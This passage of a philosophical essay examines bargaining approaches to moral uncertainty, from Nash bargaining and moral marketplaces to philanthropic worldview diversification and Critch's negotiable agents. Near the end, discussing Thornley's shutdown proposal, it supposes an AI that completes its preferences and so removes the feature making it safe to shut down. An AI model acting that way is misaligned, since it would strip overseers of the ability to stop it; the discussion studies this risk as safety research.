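Sometimes the subagents cannot make a deal with their tickets. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless the agent pushes George, a man with a heavy backpack, into its path. She has 10% credence in a theory that requires her to push him and 90% in one that forbids it. One subagent wants the chance of pushing to be as high as possible and the other wants it as low as possible, so they cannot trade. If the agent runs the lottery, she has a 10% chance of killing George.

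Kaczmarek and colleagues are divided on this result, which one of them finds plausible and another finds "wildly unattractive". They also offer a version without the lottery. The subagents bargain as if it will take place, and the agent then takes whichever option their deals have made most probable. Under this version, the agent leaves George alone and, in the mine case, still blocks neither shaft. They defend this version on the grounds that a theory of moral uncertainty should recommend a definite plan.

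The moral parliament uses the same device, a lottery that never takes place, and this version shares its weakness when similar theories fail to unite. This version also fits badly with Proportionality. Suppose Jane's fortune is ten vouchers, each of which must go to one charity. Lloyd would hold a separate lottery for each voucher, so on average six would go to deworming, and the result would approach a 60–40 split as vouchers got smaller and more numerous. If Jane instead takes the most probable option for each voucher, all ten go to deworming, though she would split cash 60–40. Since cash can't be divided below a cent, this version needs some account of when a resource is divisible enough to share.

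### Small theories with large threats

Plant imagines a donor who sees evidence that the Against Hell Foundation reliably converts people to a religion according to which conversion saves them from eternal damnation. If saving a soul is worth vastly more than saving a life, MEC can direct all the donor's money to the foundation even if the donor has almost no credence in the religion. In the marketplace, a donor with $10,000 and a one-in-a-million credence in the religion allots it one cent. Raising the stakes doesn't change that amount, because multiplying a theory's values by a constant doesn't affect its share or its deals.

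The proportional split also blocks one way the weighted Nash rule could become fanatical. Heiyau's option of burning down a hospital has no effect in the marketplace, because neither subagent would use its share to do that.

The protection fails when a fringe theory does want something that other theories consider terrible. Suppose an agent has $100, 99% credence in an ordinary theory and 1% in a fringe theory. On the ordinary theory each dollar to ordinary charities is worth 1, but each dollar spent on the fringe theory's favourite project does 200 worth of harm. The fringe theory values that project at 1 per dollar and a harmless alternative at 0.5, and it sees no value in ordinary charities. Without a deal, the fringe subagent spends its one dollar on the harmful project, and the result is worth 99 − 200 = −101 on the ordinary theory. If the ordinary subagent pays it to fund the harmless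 alternative with $b instead, the product of their gains is

(201 − b) × (0.5b − 1).

This keeps rising until b reaches 101.5, which is more than the agent has, so the fringe theory, with 1% of her credence, gets the whole $100. If the harm were 20 per dollar, the theory would get $11.50.

In the comments on Lloyd's paper, one reader raised this problem in general terms, asking whether a theory should compensate another for doing something the other considers harmful. Lloyd answered with the Coase theorem, a result in economics about bargaining over harms. Under the theorem, the harmed subagent can pay the other to stop, so the other loses that payment if it goes ahead. The reader replied that this pays polluters to pollute less, and that a subagent could make threats just to collect. But if the polluter had to pay instead, a fringe theory that considered everyone else's plans harmful could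 claim most of the agent's resources. Real markets depend on laws about what owners may do with their property, and the agent would have to write similar rules before the bargaining starts.

### How much morality can demand

In another example, George has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car when the Against Malaria Foundation asks him for the money. He is confident in common-sense morality, which permits him to keep it, but he has some credence in Singer's view that keeping it is seriously wrong. Giving is permissible on both views and keeping might be seriously wrong, so MEC requires him to give everything, however small his doubt. Plant answers that someone with 10% credence in Singer's view should give about 10%, or a little more if common-sense morality also requires some giving.

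Kaczmarek and colleagues assume that the common-sense subagent doesn't mind how its share is used, and conclude that George may give either everything or only the fraction that belongs to Singer's subagent. This conflicts with Nash's efficiency axiom, which they accept. If the common-sense subagent is indifferent, giving everything is better for Singer's subagent and harms nobody, so George must give it all. If common-sense morality considers the larger gift better, as Plant's "laudable" suggests, its subagent would choose to give anyway. George's obligation stays small only if the common-sense subagent prefers the car, perhaps because its theory gives his own interests extra weight. The marketplace can therefore moderate the demands of morality only if it includes a theory that favours keeping the money, rather than merely permitting it.

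### The analogy with ordinary risk

MacAskill and Ord (2018) note in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* that maximizing expected choice-worthiness (MEC) is often the default view, although few people had argued for it. According to MacAskill and colleagues, the main argument is that expected utility theory is the standard account of factual uncertainty, so MEC should be the standard account of moral uncertainty. The analogy also offers a reply to the objection that MEC is fanatical because it lets tiny chances of enormous stakes dominate decisions. Such chances also dominate decisions under factual uncertainty, so the problem is not unique to MEC.

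Plant tests the analogy with two choices. In the first, the agent can save a life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives. In the second, she can save a life or convert someone to a religion that she thinks has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and according to which a conversion is as good as saving a billion lives. In both choices, the long shot has an expected value of 1,000 lives. Plant thinks it reasonable to take the gamble on lives but a mistake to choose the conversion, because the billion lives would certainly have value if she saved them, while the conversion is very probably worthless. The comparison will not persuade someone who already accepts both gambles or rejects both.

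Lloyd argues that one justification for expected utility theory relies on repetition and doesn't apply to moral uncertainty. Someone who bets on thousands of dice rolls will almost certainly do best by maximising expected value, since good and bad luck average out. A moral theory's errors don't average out, because a theory that is wrong about Jane's first donation is wrong about all the later ones too. That removes one argument for MEC, but expected utility theory also applies to bets that people make only once, and its other defences don't depend on repetition.

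A more serious difference is that moral theories may have no common unit, whereas a gambler can count every outcome in dollars. But the marketplace doesn't use comparisons between theories even where they seem possible. If an agent moves her credence from one theory to another that ranks everything the same way but with stakes a hundred times higher, the marketplace's recommendations stay the same. Lloyd accepts this and denies that such comparisons ever make sense.

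Lloyd's example compares total and average utilitarianism. Suppose the world's population rises from 6 billion to 24 billion and average happiness halves. If one unit of total happiness counts the same as one unit of average happiness, the stakes are 12 billion times higher on the total view. Suppose we instead choose an exchange rate that makes the stakes equal in this case. Then in a second case, where adding a billion people to the original 6 billion lowers average happiness by 0.1%, the stakes are about 83 times higher on the total view. Lloyd thinks no exchange rate is plausible in every case. But the second result isn't obviously wrong, since a billion extra lives may well matter more on the total view than a tiny loss of average happiness does on the average view.

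The intuition in favour of splitting may reflect a bias. Lloyd mentions investors who spread their savings evenly over whatever funds they are offered, so they put four fifths into bonds when offered four bond funds and one stock fund, and four fifths into stocks when the numbers are reversed. He reports that his intuition about Jane survives reflection better than any intuition for splitting under factual uncertainty, but a defender of MEC could attribute both intuitions to the same bias.

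MEC also gives a simple explanation of why moral learning is valuable. Lloyd considers an agent with 100 units to spend and equal credence in two theories. Each theory assigns a value of 10 per unit to its favourite good, −10 to the other's favourite and 9 to a compromise good. The subagents would agree on the compromise, worth 900 to each. If an infallible oracle told the agent which theory is true, she could get 1,000 by that theory's standard, so under MEC she should be willing to give up value worth up to 100 to consult it.

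Lloyd gets the same price in the marketplace by stipulating that every subagent is certain the oracle will endorse its own theory, though at least one of them must be mistaken. If they shared the agent's belief that the two answers are equally likely, each would expect an even chance of 1,000 or −1,000. Both would prefer the certain 900 and refuse the oracle even if it were free.

### Ownership or bargaining power

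A critic can object that Plant and Lloyd assume what a theory of moral uncertainty should explain when they start by giving a theory with 60% credence 60% of the money. Credence should certainly influence the decision, but it doesn't follow that the money should be divided in proportion to it. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's rule, credence sets bargaining power instead, and the shares are proportional only when the bargain makes them so. A defender can answer that dividing money in proportion to credence is natural, while nobody has an intuitive sense of what 60% of the bargaining power would be.

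The two approaches give the same answer for Jane's 60–40 donation but different answers for fertility and contraception. At 60% credence in total utilitarianism, the weighted rule, starting from the anti-utopia point, gives everything to malaria nets, while the marketplace gives 12% to fertility. At 80% credence, the weighted rule gives 43% to fertility and the marketplace gives 56%.

Kaczmarek and colleagues call the difference between the weighted and unweighted formulas unimportant for their purposes, but the unweighted formula's result depends on how theories are counted. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in total utilitarianism, then notices that this covers two variants, with 30% each, that agree about this donation. The split without a deal stays the same, but the unweighted formula now includes the utilitarian gain twice in the product, and fertility's share rises from 12% to 21%. Plant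 lists immunity to this kind of recounting as an advantage of internal bargaining, but the unweighted formula lacks this immunity.

Jane could let credence set both the shares and the exponents. Fertility then gets 17% however she counts the variants, and the fringe theory that threatened harm gets about $4 instead of the whole $100. But this counts credence twice, because a theory with more credence starts with a larger share and also gets more from the deal. The argument from ownership justifies only the starting share.

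## Dividing a charitable budget among worldviews

Some philanthropists already divide money among moral views they cannot decide between. One is Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. When it changed its name, it reported that it had helped its founding donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

Coefficient Giving calls its approach worldview diversification. A worldview is a bundle of moral values, factual beliefs and ideas about what counts as good evidence. The organisation's *Worldview Diversification* lists four that now guide its grants. One favours measurable improvements in people's lives, another the prevention of global catastrophes, and a third scientific and technological progress, while the fourth gives weight to animals. The organisation divides money among them according to how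 credible it finds each, but claims no "precise formula".

### Chickens, humans and buckets

Open Philanthropy explained in 2018 why it did not just maximise expected value across worldviews. Suppose it has 50% credence that helping a chicken is worth 1% as much as helping a human, and 50% that it is worth nothing. If the unit of value is helping one human, helping a chicken is worth 0.005 units on average, so a grant that helps 300,000 chickens beats one that helps 1,000 humans. If the unit is helping one chicken, helping a human is worth 100 units on the 1% view and an astronomical number on the view that helping chickens is worth nothing. Even if that number is only a million, the average is 500,050, so helping a single human beats helping 300,000 chickens. Open Philanthropy found it more intuitive to use the human unit but saw no clear principle for choosing between the two.

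Open Philanthropy also wanted to leave room for exceptional opportunities. In its hypothetical case, a dollar does as much good as 5 improved years of human life if spent on campaigns for cage-free hens, 2 if spent on a treatment for a rare disease, and 0.002 if spent on the best global health charities. The treatment is a thousand times better than the usual human-focused grant but still does less good per dollar than the hen campaigns. Open Philanthropy thought the intuitive case for funding the treatment was strong.

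Open Philanthropy divided the money into "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants. It also considered letting the worldviews make deals. For example, a worldview focused on the long-term future could get more money if the risk of civilisation's collapse turned out to be high, and one focused on the present could get more if the risk turned out to be low. Open Philanthropy was willing to honour such a deal if the two worldviews would have agreed to it before anyone knew how large the risks were. But the result depends on how much the funder pretends not to know, and that choice is as open as the choice of disagreement point in Nash's rule.

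This resembles a bargain, but Open Philanthropy stated no utilities or disagreement point. Staff were to compare their preferred shares, and the donors would make the final decision. The plan could also give a worldview more money because it had more at stake, whether or not the others would accept the loss. Open Philanthropy expected to spend at least half of the money on the long-term future. It also expected to give about 10% to what it called straightforward charity, and at least $50 million a year each to policy work and scientific research, partly for practical reasons that did not come from any single worldview.

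Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objects that fixed buckets can waste money by every worldview's standards. Suppose a choice made for the human-focused bucket raises human welfare by 1 unit and reduces animal welfare by 10, while a choice made for the animal-focused bucket raises animal welfare by 1 and reduces human welfare by 10. Undoing both choices would add 9 units of each. Sempere suggests letting the worldviews trade funding, or having them negotiate one exchange rate in advance and then act as a single agent. The second suggestion amounts to MEC with a negotiated exchange rate.

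### The Moral Parliament Tool

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built software, the Moral Parliament Tool, that applies exact rules to such choices. The tool describes each worldview by weights from 0 to 1 on matters such as which creatures count, whether future people count, what makes an outcome good, and how much risk is acceptable. In the tool, a Kantian gives full weight to humans and none to animals, values justice but not pleasure, and avoids risk.

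The tool has 19 invented projects, from treating tuberculosis to promoting the arts. Each has a scale, which is the value it would probably create if it succeeded and everything it did mattered fully. The tool scores each project on each worldview by combining the project's scale and its chances of success, failure and harm with the worldview's weights. Users express their credences as numbers of delegates, then choose a rule.

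Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* explains the rules. They include my favourite theory, MEC, several voting methods, and maximin, which makes the lowest score from any worldview as high as possible. The option called Moral Marketplace is the proportional split without any trading, and Nash Bargaining adds deals from which every worldview gains. (Rethink Priorities adds in a footnote that Nash Bargaining also needs comparisons between worldviews. It doesn't, because Nash's rule is scale-invariant.)

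By default, a project's value rises with the square root of its funding, so four times the money does twice as much good. Under a given worldview, the best way to divide its money is then to fund each project in proportion to the square of its score.

Rethink Priorities ran the tool on four charities: MiracleFeet, which treats clubfoot; one that gives children antimalarial drugs; one that provides contraception; and Heifer International, which gives farm animals to poor families. One worldview uses the moral weights of the charity evaluator GiveWell, which leave out animals. The other also counts the suffering of farmed animals. Rethink Priorities gives the scores and Heifer's 18% as numbers but describes the other budgets in words, so the remaining percentages below are derived from the scores and the square-root assumption.

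| | MiracleFeet | Malaria drugs | Heifer | Contraception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with GiveWell's weights | 1,299 | 1,106 | 826 | 454 |
| Score with farmed animals counted | 1,169 | 998 | 366 | 419 |
| Budget with GiveWell's weights alone | 44% | 32% | 18% | 5% |
| MEC, equal credences | 48% | 35% | 11% | 6% |
| Moral Marketplace, equal credences | 48% | 35% | 11% | 6% |
| Maximin, equal credences | 51% | 37% | 5% | 7% |

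The animal-inclusive worldview gives every charity a lower score than GiveWell's worldview does, so it is worse off under any budget, and maximin chooses the budget it ranks highest. Doubling all its scores leaves its own recommendations unchanged, but GiveWell's worldview then becomes the worse off, and maximin gives Heifer 18%. MEC and the marketplace produce nearly the same budget because the two worldviews recommend the same use for most of the money. Bargaining could also add almost nothing, since no other budget would raise the worldviews' combined value more than about 0.001% above the marketplace's.

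### Eight million dollars or nothing

The choice of rule matters far more when the stakes are enormous under one worldview. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* describes a later tool that uses estimates for real funds. In one run, a donor with $10 million is uncertain between two worldviews with the same values, including concern for the far future. The donor has 20% credence in taking the estimates at face value and 80% in giving little or no weight to the most optimistic outcomes.

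| Fund | Score at face value | Sceptical score |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio, which works on biosecurity | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

If each worldview spends its own share, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million. Under MEC, Sentinel Bio gets the whole $10 million.

Rethink Priorities says MEC's result arises because astronomical scores on one side overwhelm scores of about 10⁴ on the other. But the sceptical worldview's score for Sentinel Bio is also astronomical, but negative. If the donor's credence in the face-value worldview fell below about 4.4%, the expected harm of funding Sentinel Bio would outweigh the expected benefit, and MEC would allocate the whole budget to GiveWell. At 4% credence, the proportional split would still give Sentinel Bio $400,000.

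Rethink Priorities also used the Moral Parliament Tool to model the effective altruism movement. Drawing on a 2019 survey, it made two thirds of the delegates utilitarians and offered them nine projects in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk. My Favourite Theory prioritised catastrophic risk. MEC selected shrimp welfare and AI projects, and ranked-choice voting allocated the whole budget to shrimp welfare. Moral Marketplace and Nash Bargaining produced similar allocations and spread the money most widely.

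Such runs can measure how sensitive a budget is to the rule, because the worldviews, credences and projects stay fixed. They can't settle which rule is right, because two donors can accept all the same numbers and still disagree about whether MEC's $10 million is fanatical or a sensible bet. The inputs also involve judgement, since Rethink Priorities chose default scales that gave intuitive rankings. Multiplying one project's scale by ten made it a favourite under both MEC and Nash Bargaining, though not under approval voting. Scale invariance doesn't prevent this, because the change raised one project relative to its rivals.

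### When worldviews can make a deal

Nash Bargaining and Moral Marketplace differ in the tool only when the worldviews find a deal, which Rethink Priorities says happens "somewhat rarely". A simple case helps explain why. Suppose two worldviews each control half of a budget and returns don't diminish. Each values a dollar for its favourite project at 1 and a dollar for the other's favourite at 0, so splitting the budget is worth 0.5 per dollar to both. If both value a shared project at b, they gain by funding it together only if b is more than 0.5. *Metanormative Methods* gives the same rule of thumb, that a compromise must be at least half as good as each side's favourite. A worldview that controls 80% of the money would abandon its favourite only for a project at least 80% as good.

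Philanthropic worldviews seldom share such a project, because some aim to help animals, others people alive now, and others future generations. Pandemic prevention may appeal to the last two. Closely related worldviews, such as two versions of utilitarianism, have more projects in common.

Diminishing returns further reduce the gains from a deal. If both worldviews value the shared project at 0.75, a deal raises the value to each by 50% when returns are constant, but only by about 1.5% under the tool's square-root rule. Under that rule, each worldview would spend 36% of its share on the shared project even without a deal.

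The threshold falls when the worldviews' favourite projects work against each other. If each dollar spent on one side's favourite does harm worth h by the other's standard, the split is worth only (1 − h)/2 to each, and both prefer any shared project worth more than that. In Rethink Priorities' example, which resembles Jane's choice between fertility and contraception, one worldview supports gun-rights groups and another supports gun control. If their donations cancel out, h is 1, and both gain by giving everything to Oxfam, even if they value it only slightly.

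This deal is possible because the disagreement point is bad, but the deal saves money only compared with a plan to fund both groups, which a single funder would have little reason to adopt. With equal credences and comparable scales, MEC also picks Oxfam.

A disagreement point that is bad for only one side may not help the two sides reach a deal. In the $10 million example, the sceptical worldview considers the Sentinel Bio grant disastrous and would give up a lot to redirect it. But the far-future worldview's best alternative is a nuclear safety fund, which the sceptical worldview considers slightly more harmful than Sentinel Bio, so the far-future worldview has nothing acceptable to offer.

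Two worldviews can also trade without a shared project if each objects to the other's top choice more strongly than the other prefers that choice to its own second choice. For example, a worldview focused on poverty might avoid projects that expand factory farming if, in return, one focused on animals avoids projects that burden the poor.

The tool did find a deal in a run that divided money among chickens, fish, shrimp and insects. One worldview strongly favoured shrimp and insects, and the other favoured chickens. The deal moved the money for fish to the other three groups.

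With three or more worldviews, the tool's Nash option can block useful deals because it requires every party to gain. If two worldviews found a better use for their own shares and a third was indifferent, the deal would fail because the third would gain nothing. In an ordinary market, the first two would not need the third's consent.

### Wagers and loans

Subagents representing worldviews with no projects in common can still bet with each other. If they hold different factual beliefs, for example about how fast AI will advance, each may expect to win. They can't both expect to win if the agent keeps facts separate from values and gives all the subagents the same probabilities. Even then, they can gain from a bet if money is worth more to one of them in some circumstances than in others.

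Suppose a long-term and a near-term worldview each have $50 million, and there is an even chance that the risk of a global catastrophe turns out to be high. A dollar is worth three times as much to the long-term worldview if the risk is high as if it is low, while its value to the near-term worldview is the same either way. They agree that the near-term worldview will give the long-term one $20 million if the risk is high and receive $25 million from it if the risk is low. Although they agree about the odds, both expect to gain: the near-term worldview by $2.5 million, and the long-term worldview by the equivalent of $17.5 million in the low-risk case.

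A loan works in a similar way across time. If a dollar spent on AI safety does twice as much good now as in ten years, while a dollar spent on global health does the same good at either date, the AI worldview could borrow $10 million now and repay $15 million in ten years. Each worldview would gain the equivalent of $5 million in later spending. The lender needs assurance of repayment, which a single funder can provide more easily than a group of independent donors.

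Rethink Priorities thinks wagers may be among the most common deals in real moral bargaining, since they don't depend on finding the right project. The Moral Parliament Tool cannot model bargains that unfold over time, so the rarity of deals in its runs is weak evidence about how often worldviews could bargain.

### Averaging the rules

Rethink Priorities now uses several of these rules to distribute real donations through its Cross-Cause Fund. According to its *Methodology*, each of six rules, including MEC and Nash bargaining, gives a division of the whole budget. The fund follows the average of these divisions, weighted by Rethink Priorities' credence in each rule. If the donor with $10 million used this method with equal credence in MEC and proportional splitting, Sentinel Bio would receive $6 million and GiveWell $4 million.

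Averaging gives each rule a share of the money, just as the moral marketplace gives each theory a share. Averaging is therefore itself a choice of rule, and a donor who rejects proportional splitting between theories has no obvious reason to accept it between rules. It can also undo the deals reached through bargaining. Suppose that, in the gun example, one rule gives everything to Oxfam and another divides the money between the two gun groups. If the donor has equal credence in the two rules, half the budget still goes to groups whose efforts cancel out.

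## Keeping a bargain over time

Averaging across rules can undo a deal that the subagents have made. An agent that uses only one rule can also undo a deal if it applies the rule again when the deal is half finished.

### Drawing again

When Alice's dinner cost the whole £20, the weighted Nash rule, starting from the anti-utopia point, matched the odds to her credences, with 40% for the nets and 60% for the dinner. Suppose she draws lots and the draw selects the nets. She hasn't paid yet, and her options, her credences and the disagreement point are the same as before the draw. If she applies the rule again, the result is another draw, because buying the nets for certain gives the lenient subagent nothing and makes the product of the gains zero, while a new draw has a product of about 0.51.

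Alice might never buy anything, and she could even lose her money. Because any certain purchase has a product of zero, she would accept a new draw even if each one carried a 10% risk of losing the £20. After ten such draws, she has only a 35% chance of still having the money. Measured from the start, the subagents' expected gains fall from 0.4 and 0.6 to about 0.14 and 0.21. Both subagents would have rejected this series of draws, but the rule favours each draw when it is offered. MEC never leads to this, because a lottery can't have a higher expected choiceworthiness than its best prize.

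### The independence axiom

The Nash rule can rank a lottery above all of its prizes because it violates an axiom of expected utility theory called independence. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers L to M should also prefer a 20% chance of L to a 20% chance of M, provided the other 80% brings the same thing in both cases. (Nash's own independence axiom is a different condition, which concerns the removal of options.)

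Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show the violation with the example of James, who is dividing money between poverty and animal welfare. Measured from the anti-utopia point, giving everything to either charity has a product of zero, so the two options tie. Independence requires a coin toss between them to tie with both, but the toss has a higher product. Every version of MEC satisfies the axiom, so the Nash rule is not a version of MEC. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't consider the violation an objection in itself, because any real alternative to MEC must break at least one axiom of expected utility theory.

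Whether the violation does any harm depends on how the agent treats possibilities that are no longer open. The researcher Scott Garrabrant discussed this in a 2022 series of posts on what he calls geometric rationality. *unpacking geometric rationality* later presented the same ideas in smaller steps. A geometrically rational agent calculates a lottery's expected utility under each of several utility functions, then takes the weighted geometric average of the results. This average is the weighted Nash product with a disagreement point of zero.

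In Garrabrant's example, a couple must choose a city. One partner prefers Atlanta and the other prefers Boston, but there is an 80% chance that the second partner will be offered a job in California. Garrabrant gives no utilities, so these are illustrative:

| Plan | Value to the Atlanta partner | Value to the Boston partner | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Boston | 3 | 3 | 9 |
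| California | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 3.2 | 8.2 | 26.2 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 3.0 | 8.6 | 25.8 |

If California were not a possibility, the couple would choose Boston. With an 80% chance of California, they make Atlanta their fallback. The partner who prefers Boston already expects so much from California that this partner loses only 5% from the switch to Atlanta, while the other gains 7%.

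Suppose the offer never comes. If the couple apply the rule again, they choose Boston. A trader who knows this can charge them a dollar before the news to change their fallback from Boston to Atlanta and another dollar afterwards to change it back, so they lose two dollars and end up with their original plan.

*On The Independence Axiom* explains the general problem using a 1988 result by Peter Hammond, who proved that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and always chooses by looking only at what can still happen. An agent that violates independence therefore has to give up one of these habits. If it abandons its plans, the trader can take its money.

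*On The Independence Axiom* favors what Edward McClennen called resolute choice, in which the agent picks the best overall plan at the start and carries it out, even when another option looks better later. A resolute couple would refuse the trader's second offer and move to Atlanta. Another strategy is sophisticated choice, in which the couple predict that they would switch to Boston, so they never pay to make Atlanta the fallback. They lose no money, but they miss the plan they ranked highest.

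Garrabrant sides with the resolute couple. In his view they do not want to switch, because the Boston partner did so well in the futures where the job came through. He also thinks a couple who never discussed a fallback should now do what they would have planned if they had thought about it.

That extension is harder to accept, because the answer depends on which earlier moment the couple imagine. With the values in the table, they would have planned on Boston if they had put the chance of California below about 43%, and on Atlanta if they had put it above about 64%. Unlike a couple who made a plan and can look up what they agreed, a couple who didn't must invent the odds, much as Open Philanthropy had to decide how much knowledge to set aside when imagining an agreement between its worldviews.

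### One bargain with fixed weights

An agent can stick to a bargain without reconsidering lost possibilities at every step. It bargains once, converts the result into a fixed weight for each theory, and from then on maximises the weighted sum. If u* is the Nash solution, the weight for theory i is

wᵢ = pᵢ / (uᵢ* − dᵢ),

which is the agent's credence in the theory divided by its subagent's gain.

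To see why this works, compare u* with any other feasible option u. Because the feasible set is convex, the agent could choose a lottery that gives u with a small probability t and u* otherwise. This changes subagent i's gain by t(uᵢ − uᵢ*). For small t, the logarithm of the Nash product changes by about t times

p₁(u₁ − u₁*) / (u₁* − d₁) + … + pₙ(uₙ − uₙ*) / (uₙ* − dₙ).

This sum can't be positive, because then the lottery would have a larger product than u*, which has the largest. The sum equals the weighted score of u minus the weighted score of u*, so no feasible option scores higher than u*.

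We can check this with Alice's divisible £20 and its square-root frontier. With equal credences and a disagreement point of (0, 0), the Nash solution was (0.67, 0.58). The weights are therefore 0.5/0.667 = 0.75 for the demanding theory and 0.5/0.577 = 0.866 for the lenient one. With these weights, giving £13.33 scores 1.000, compared with 0.996 for £15 and 0.999 for £12.36. A maximiser using them gives £13.33, the same amount as under the Nash rule.

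The couple can do the same. If they weight their utilities by 1/3.2 and 1/8.2, California scores 2.16, Atlanta 1.37 and Boston 1.30. When the job falls through, they still prefer Atlanta to Boston, without having to consider California. They violated independence only while they were bargaining, and now they satisfy it.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If several parties agree on the probabilities, an agent acting for all of them can reach the Pareto frontier by maximising a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. The theorem does not specify the weights, but the Nash rule supplies one set. An agent that bargains once and keeps the weights is in effect using MEC, with an exchange rate between theories that comes from the bargain. That rate reflects the options and disagreement point at the time of the bargain and does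 not measure how much is at stake on each theory.

The weights do not always identify a single option. When Alice can't divide the £20, her weights are 0.4/0.4 and 0.6/0.6, so both are 1, and the nets, the dinner and every lottery between them tie. She no longer has a reason to pay for another draw. But under these weights she could also buy the dinner without drawing, so she has to run the lottery once and remember the result.

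*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) describes the same limitation for machines with several owners. Where the frontier is flat, the weights leave a whole stretch of it tied, and some points on that stretch may be worse for one owner than no deal. Critch suggests adjusting the utilities slightly so that the frontier curves.

Fixed weights can also go badly wrong in choices that the bargain did not anticipate. Suppose Alice gets another £20 next year, and this time the lenient subagent values every pound equally. Since 0.866 is more than 0.75, the fixed weights make her keep all of it. A new bargain would have her give £10. If she had foreseen both years and bargained over them together, she would have given £15 in the first year and £7.50 in the second. Keeping the old weights is the worst of these policies by the Nash rule's standard, with a two-year product of 1.05,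 against 1.26 for separate bargains and 1.27 for the joint one. This is another instance of the small-worlds problem, since fixed weights make an agent consistent but only carry out the bargain it struck.

### Subagents with vetoes

Alice could also stop the repeated draws by letting each subagent veto any change, which makes the current state the disagreement point. Once a draw has selected the nets, the demanding subagent vetoes another draw because it already has its best result.

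John Wentworth argued in 2019 that an agent could avoid wasting resources even if it acted like a committee that needs unanimous consent. No trade makes any member worse off, so the agent never loses resources by trading in a circle. Such an agent has incomplete preferences. It may refuse to swap A for B and also refuse to swap B for A, so no single utility function describes it.

Wentworth later changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that subagents with vetoes can usually do better by signing a contract. In its example, two people share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. David values mushroom at 1, pepperoni at 2 and anchovy at 3, while John values them at 2, 3 and 1. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni.

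Suppose they start with mushroom 30% of the time and anchovy 70% of the time. They then get one offer, which is anchovy if they have mushroom and pepperoni if they have anchovy. With vetoes, they refuse every offer, and the average utility is 2.4 for David and 1.3 for John. If both gave up their vetoes, David would be worse off, because he would trade away anchovy too often.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. John gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability 3/7. They still end up with anchovy 70% of the time, but pepperoni replaces mushroom in the other 30%. David's average rises to 2.7 and John's to 1.6.

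Wentworth and Lorell conclude that subagents have a reason to keep signing such contracts until they act as a single utility maximiser, unless bargaining breaks down. That brings the committee back to something like an agent with fixed weights. They acknowledge a gap in the argument, which is that their subagents consider the future when they sign contracts but ignore it when they trade.

Elliott Thornley, who had proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that do not resist shutdown, based a reply on this gap. A committee that looks ahead can accept anchovy because it expects to swap it for pepperoni, and so avoids the loss without a contract. To do this reliably, the committee has to let its earlier choices constrain its later ones. Researchers disagree about whether that eventually completes its preferences. This matters for Thornley's proposal because an AI that gained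 by completing its preferences might remove the feature that made it safe to shut down.

Vetoes work poorly under moral uncertainty in any case, because they don't depend on credence. A theory in which Alice has 1% credence could block any change from the status quo, just as it could when "do nothing" was the disagreement point.

### Parties with different beliefs

Wentworth and Lorell's contract assumes that David and John agree about which offers are likely. If they disagree, they can also make bets, and Critch shows that an efficient agreement must include these bets.

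Critch considers two parties, such as two countries or a couple, who build a machine to act for both. They have different goals and beliefs, and each knows what the other believes. In the main example, the machine will divide a cake. Each party values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but one is 90% sure that it will look red to the machine, and the other is 90% sure that it will look green.

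If the machine always splits the cake, each party gets 20. If it instead gives a red cake to the party who predicted red and a green cake to the party who predicted green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A machine with fixed weights cannot follow this second policy, because its weights determine whether it splits the cake or gives it to one particular party, and seeing the colour does not change that choice.

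Critch proves that to be Pareto optimal, the machine must multiply each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the machine has observed. If the weights start out equal and the machine sees something to which one party assigned a probability of 75% and the other 25%, the weights become 3 to 1. A second observation with the same probabilities makes them 9 to 1. The machine must also use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party.

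The proof rests on how the parties evaluate a plan in advance. A party's expected utility is a sum over everything the machine might observe. Each term is the probability the party gives to an observation, multiplied by the utility the party expects if it occurs. The weighted total for both parties therefore splits into a separate part for each observation o:

w₁P₁(o)E₁(U₁ | o) + w₂P₂(o)E₂(U₂ | o).

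Here P₁(o) is the probability that the first party assigns to o, and E₁(U₁ | o) is the utility it expects after o. The machine can maximise each part separately, so after observing o it acts with weights w₁P₁(o) and w₂P₂(o). If the parties share the same beliefs, the two probabilities are equal and the ratio of the weights never changes, which is Harsanyi's case. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent on this principle and observed it settling such bets.

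Whether this applies to a single uncertain agent depends on what its subagents believe. Most moral theories, such as utilitarianism or an absolute ban on killing, make no predictions, so their subagents should use the agent's own probabilities, and their weights should stay fixed. But some candidates combine values with factual claims. A religion may predict that prayers are answered, and a philanthropic worldview may include a view about how fast AI will advance. If the claims can't be separated from the values, the agent should become more confident in the whole package when its predictions come true. This update is the same calculation as Critch's multiplication.

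If the connection is accidental, the rule gives the wrong result. Suppose Alice learned about animal welfare from someone who also forecasts elections well. The forecasts aren't evidence about the moral status of chickens, so she should separate them from the moral theory before she sets up the bargain. Critch notes that philosophers often consider this mixing of "is" and "ought" a mistake. He also suggests that a person whose weights shifted this way might feel as if they were learning the answer to a moral question.

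### When credences change

A moral argument may also change Alice's credences. Suppose she has equal credence in her two theories and is about to read a book on obligations to strangers. She thinks it equally likely that the book will raise her credence in the demanding theory to 75% or lower it to 25%. She will divide the £20 after reading it, with the same square-root frontier as before. She could keep the weights from a bargain made now, bargain afresh after reading, or have the subagents agree now on what to do in each case.

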